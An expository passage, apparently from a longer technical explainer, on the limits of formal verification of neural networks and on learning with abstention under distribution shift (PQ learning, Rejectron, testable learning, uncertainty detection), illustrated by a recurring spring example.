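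Splitting gives a definite answer for any ReLU network, given enough time. But each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 50 can produce about 10¹⁵. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Methods that avoid splitting are faster, but they may return no verdict, and their limits can loosen quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds for some of the inner layers, the final limits moved by 2.5 to 5.6 in networks with four layers and by more than 700 in a network with six.

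### How large the networks are

Teams compare their verification tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list 25 sets of problems, including these:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | What the tools had to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify small photographs with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The class stays the same when each colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
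| Estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | For example, the estimate moves in the right direction as the measurements change |
| Predict settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | The settings break physical limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| Generate pictures of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | The vehicle appears at about the requested distance |
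| Classify large photographs | 138 million | up to 150,528 | The class stays the same when one or more pixels change slightly |

These are the sizes of all the networks in the competition, whether or not any tool verified them. A tool gained 10 points for a right verdict, lost 150 for a wrong one, and scored nothing if it ran out of time. Parameter count is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The picture generator is large but has only five inputs that can vary. The transformers are small because their designers cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

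One entrant, SobolBox, spreads sample inputs evenly over the region and refines the most extreme outputs it finds. If it finds no violation, it reports that the property holds, a verdict its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox came last of seven tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still describe the competition's aim as comparing how fast the tools are and how large a network they can handle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin obtained a complete proof in 2026 for an image classifier from the 2024 competition. The 2025 networks for the same image collection had between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about a transformer's internal workings from a single input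 to a small neighbourhood around it, for models up to the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

Proofs about every possible prompt are much further away. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query a model may, in the worst case, have to try every string. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. A verifier that uses the model's parameters can do better if the inputs have a structure it can exploit, such as when they all follow a simple grammar.

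### A proof needs a specification

Formal methods require a precise mathematical definition of correctness, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) stresses. Suppose a network has learned the spring's length from readings up to 10 kilograms. A verifier could prove that its output stays within 0.1 centimetres of 10 + 2x for every load up to 15 kilograms. The proof would make us certain about the learned function, but it would not show whether the spring itself follows 10 + 2x at 15 kilograms. For the second spring, the network would be wrong at that load by more than 16 centimetres.

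The most common specification, local robustness, requires the network to give every input within a small distance of a labelled example the same answer as the label. This assumes that such small changes never alter the right answer. The guarantee covers many small regions around known examples, but not new kinds of image.

Physical laws can support specifications that apply beyond the sampled region. In a power grid, the power entering a junction must equal the power leaving it, whether or not the training data included similar conditions. But predicted settings can obey every such law without being the best ones, so this specification covers only part of what users want. For the picture generator, a second network measures the distance to the vehicle. A proof then shows that the two networks agree, but both could be wrong.

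### Refusing some inputs

When nobody can specify the right outputs, a system can at least decline to answer where its data don't determine the answer. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem for this approach that holds for any change in the input distribution. The framework is called PQ learning, after the training distribution P and the new distribution Q.

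The learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which to use it, and refuses all others. The target must belong to a known class of VC dimension d, and the correct output for each input must not change. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system wrongly answers at most a fraction 2ε of new inputs and refuses at most a fraction ε of inputs from P, where

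ε = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then looks for another candidate in the class that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. If it finds one, it refuses every input on which the two disagree and searches again among the rest. It stops when no candidate disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs. The target function is one of the candidates and agrees with h on the training examples, so the search would have continued if h were still wrong on more than that fraction.

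The learner in the earlier example had to predict which loads permanently stretch a spring. The candidate limits ran from 0 to 20 kilograms, and the spring recovered from every training load between 0 and 10. If h has a limit of 20, a candidate with a limit just above the heaviest training load agrees with h on the training data but disagrees on almost every load between 10 and 15. Rejectron therefore rejects those loads. They make up a third of the new loads if these are spread evenly from 0 to 15, and denser sampling below 10 kilograms would not reduce that share.

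For a class of VC dimension 1, with 100,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.01, ε is about 0.032. The system then gives wrong answers to at most 6.4 per cent of new inputs. Because this percentage also counts the inputs it refuses, a system that refuses nine inputs in ten could be wrong in more than half of its answers. With 10 million inputs of each kind, the limit falls from 6.4 to about 0.7 per cent. To halve the error, PQ learning needs roughly four times as much data, compared with roughly twice as much for ordinary learning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the fourfold increase for every class.

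There is no comparable limit on how many new inputs the system refuses. The refusal rate on Q is at most the refusal rate on P plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. If P and Q have no inputs in common, this distance is 1, and the system may refuse every input from Q. More data from P makes the system's answers more reliable, but may never lead it to answer inputs from the new region.

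The unlabelled new inputs are essential. Even a good classifier makes some mistakes, and someone who finds an input it misclassifies can submit that input repeatedly. The input may look normal on its own, but a thousand copies of it look unusual. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which might each have passed as normal but looked suspicious as a group.

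### Costs of refusal

Goldwasser and colleagues assume that some method can always find the best-fitting candidate, but finding it may take too much computation. Kalai and Kanade later showed that, if a widely held conjecture is right, PQ learning with an arbitrary training distribution is computationally hard even for some very simple rules. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first efficient algorithms for several classes by assuming a particular training distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction.

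Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, extended this to rules made of s alternatives, each a combination of yes-or-no conditions. With d conditions to choose from, the running time now grows roughly as d to the power log²s, down from roughly d to the power √s. The result assumes that the training inputs are uniformly random strings of yes and no, which real data rarely are.

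The bound also covers cases in which no candidate fits perfectly. Suppose the best candidate is wrong on 0.1 per cent of inputs under both distributions. If the system may refuse 10 per cent of familiar inputs, the bound allows errors on about 2 per cent of new inputs. If it may refuse only 1 per cent, the bound rises to about 20 per cent. A small amount of noise can therefore lead to either frequent refusals or a high bound on errors.

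*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) balances the two by assigning a penalty to each refusal, so the learner can minimise a single total loss without having to determine whether an input came from P or Q. Someone still has to choose the penalty, and in a sequence of decisions the appropriate penalty depends on when the refusal comes. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies PQ learning to systems that imitate an expert and halt in unfamiliar situations. A delivery robot can usually stop safely, but a system landing an aircraft needs somebody to take over if it halts.

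### Accepting or rejecting a whole dataset

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) lets the learner reject the entire set of new inputs instead of choosing which ones to reject. The learner again receives labelled training examples and unlabelled new inputs. If it accepts, its error on the new distribution is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If the new distribution is the same as the training distribution, it must accept with probability at least 1 − δ, so it cannot meet the error guarantee by always rejecting.

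One method calculates, over the new inputs, the average of each variable, of each product of two variables, and so on up to products of k variables. It rejects the new inputs if any of these averages differs much from its value under the training distribution. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the answer. This works for targets that lie between two polynomials of degree k whose average gap is small. With 100 input variables, there are about 5,000 averages to check when k is 2 and about 47 trillion when k is 10.

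Another method can accept inputs far outside the sampled region. Suppose the training loads include some that stretch the spring permanently, and they place its limit between 8.3 and 8.4 kilograms. The surviving candidates disagree only about loads in that gap. They all predict damage for loads between 12 and 15 kilograms, so the learner can accept any new load in that range and be right. This guarantee comes from the assumption that there is a single limit and from the data that locate it.

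Klivans and colleagues prove that certifying a learned function's error under a distribution shift can be much harder than learning the function. A monotone function of d yes-or-no inputs never switches from yes to no when one of its inputs switches from no to yes. Known algorithms learn such functions under the uniform distribution in time of order 2^√d, ignoring smaller factors, but every learner that also certifies its error under a shift needs time of order 2^d. With 100 inputs, that is about a thousand steps compared with about 10³⁰.

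*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) presents the first efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the running time grows polynomially if the training inputs are bounded and not too unevenly spread. For deeper networks with more general units, it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The certified error also includes λ, the term in the domain-adaptation bound that nobody can measure without correct answers for the new inputs.

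### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Many systems use the simpler approach of calculating an uncertainty score for each input and refusing to answer when the score is high. Gaussian processes show what such a score can and can't do. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the value at each input follows a bell curve, and the values at nearby inputs tend to be similar.

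Suppose we model a spring's departure from the line 10 + 2x this way. Before any readings, the departure at every load has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the correlation between two loads falls as e^(−r/5), where r is the difference between them in kilograms. With exact readings up to 10 kilograms, the standard deviation at a distance r beyond the last reading is

10·√(1 − e^(−2r/5)).

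The uncertainty is 2 centimetres at 10.1 kilograms, 5.7 at 11 and 9.3 at 15. It returns to the original 10 centimetres far from the data. Under this model, predictions beyond the last reading depend only on that reading, so ten thousand readings leave the same uncertainty at 15 kilograms as eleven readings do.

Using a correlation proportional to e^(−r²) instead makes the functions analytic. As exact readings below 10 kilograms become denser, the uncertainty at 15 kilograms then falls to zero. This model gives the second spring a probability of zero, so its prediction for that spring would be wrong despite showing no uncertainty. The reliability of the score therefore depends on the smoothness assumption.

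Far from the training data, a neural network's uncertainty often does not even return to its original level. A classifier turns its class scores into probabilities, and in a ReLU network those scores eventually change linearly as an input moves away in a fixed direction. If there are two classes and the gap between their scores is 0.5 times the distance, the leading class has a probability of 0.993 at distance 10 and 0.99995 at distance 20. Ulmer and Cinà (2021) prove in *Know Your Limits* that, under mild conditions, the probabilities approach fixed values as any one input variable grows. The usual uncertainty scores for groups of networks also approach fixed values, so they do not keep rising as the input gets further from the data. The predictions of the image networks that Kang and colleagues tested drifted towards a cautious constant instead, so confidence far from the data depends on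 the network and on how the input changes.

### When detection can be learned

Some limits apply to every detector. Let A be the set of inputs that set off its alarm. Its false-alarm rate is P(A) and its rate of missed new inputs is 1 − Q(A). The difference between Q(A) and P(A) cannot exceed the total variation distance, so

false alarms + misses ≥ 1 − distance.

If old loads are spread evenly from 0 to 10 kilograms and new ones from 0 to 15, the distance between the two distributions is 1/3, so the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to at least 2/3. An alarm that sounds above 10 kilograms reaches this minimum. It gives no false alarms and misses two thirds of the new loads, all of which are within the old range.

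A detector that learns only from old inputs can also miss a change, because the new inputs might all fall within whatever set it accepts. Unlabelled new inputs help, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove guarantees for a version of Rejectron that uses no labels. It looks for pairs of candidates that agree on the old inputs but disagree on many of the new ones. This works because it looks only for differences that could affect an answer. Detecting every kind of difference between two distributions is much harder. Klivans and colleagues note that even in simple cases, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the number of input variables. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) likewise builds on Rejectron to test only for harmful changes.

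### Distant inputs that the data determine

Rocha and colleagues constructed an example in which an input's unfamiliarity was a poor indicator of whether the data determined the answer. The target function was sin(x² + y²). They trained on 1,200 points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, then tested on points between 2.2 and 4 units away.

The training points cover values of u = x² + y² from 1 to 4.84, and the sine repeats whenever u increases by 2π, or about 6.28. The sine therefore has the same value at u = 9, well outside the data, as at u of about 2.72, which is within the training range. A point with u = 6 has no such counterpart. Of the distant points, 56.3 per cent had a counterpart in the training range, so the data and the repetition together determined the values at those points.

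A program that searched through formulas found sin(x² + y²), which fitted the training data about 10³⁰ times better than any rival. The formula's error on the 56.3 per cent was about 10⁻¹⁶. A group of six neural networks had an average error of 4.43 on these points and 4.21 on the others. The true values all lie between −1 and 1, so always answering zero would have given a far smaller error than the networks did.

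The usual warning signs, distance from the training data and disagreement among the six networks, were stronger at the points whose answers the data determined. These points were on average 1.16 units from their nearest training point, against 0.82 for the others. In a random pair with one point of each kind, the determined point was the more distant one 69 per cent of the time. A system that refused the most distant points would have refused mainly those whose answers it could have worked out.

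This is a convincing case against treating distance as a measure of ignorance. It is weaker support for Rocha and colleagues' claim that the exact model can certify what the data determine. The training points cover only 0.61 of one cycle, so they cannot show whether the function repeats. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine from the available operations, the best remaining formula fitted noticeably worse, so the method can expose some wrong assumptions, but only if they affect the fit inside the sampled region.

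### Sampling where the candidates disagree

Collecting data in a region can give more certainty about the function's behaviour there. The most useful new samples are those on which the candidate functions that fit the existing data disagree. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) connects this disagreement with abstention. A system can answer only where all these candidates agree and abstain elsewhere, so the inputs it refuses are the ones worth testing. Each new example can widen the range of inputs it answers but never narrow it.

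Suppose the spring's limit could be anywhere between 10 and 20 kilograms. A test at 15 rules out half the candidates, whichever way it turns out. A second test at 12.5 or 17.5 halves the rest, and ten tests locate the limit to within about 10 grams. Evenly spaced tests would need more than a thousand to do the same. (If a test stretches the spring, the experimenter needs another identical spring to continue.)

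A single rough reading at 15 kilograms is enough to distinguish the two springs that are identical up to 10 kilograms, but an ordinary ruler cannot tell them apart at 10.1 kilograms. A reading of 40 centimetres at 15 kilograms would still be consistent with functions that depart from the straight line at 13 or 17 kilograms. Taking readings at every kilogram up to 15 extends the sampled region to 15 kilograms, so with a limit on the slope, the same error bounds apply throughout it.

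Targeted sampling saves far fewer tests when the problem is a rare exception. If a machine fails only in a band 0.1 units wide between settings of 10 and 20, a successful test rules out only the bands that contain the tested setting. Finding the band can take about 100 tests, however well they are chosen. Targeted sampling also depends on having the right candidates. Several ReLU networks may all continue in nearly the same straight line and agree on a wrong answer, and then looking for inputs where they disagree will never reveal the mistake. Adding some random samples from the new region protects against this.

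### Keeping to the tested region

The remaining option is to prevent use outside the tested region. A mechanical stop can keep a spring from carrying more than 10 kilograms. For a control system with a few numerical inputs, a simple program can check that each input is within its tested range, although the combination may still be untested. Nobody has an equally simple check for photographs or sentences, so restricting those inputs depends on a detector with the weaknesses described above.

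Restriction also means giving up the answers that users may need most. In the earlier hospital example, a tenth of the new patients were children, and the training data included none. Excluding children removes the risk of a wrong automated diagnosis for them, but staff must then examine every child. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that refusals can fall unfairly on particular groups. Their example is software that guesses gender from photographs and makes many more mistakes on people with dark skin, probably because it learned mostly from pictures of people with light skin. In such cases, they recommend collecting more varied training data, even at greater expense, or not using machine learning at all.

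The target function can change even if inputs stay within the sampled region. The spring may weaken with age and stretch further under a load of 5 kilograms than it did when the experimenter took the readings. Even a system that never leaves its sampled region therefore needs occasional new readings from within it, which can reveal such changes.
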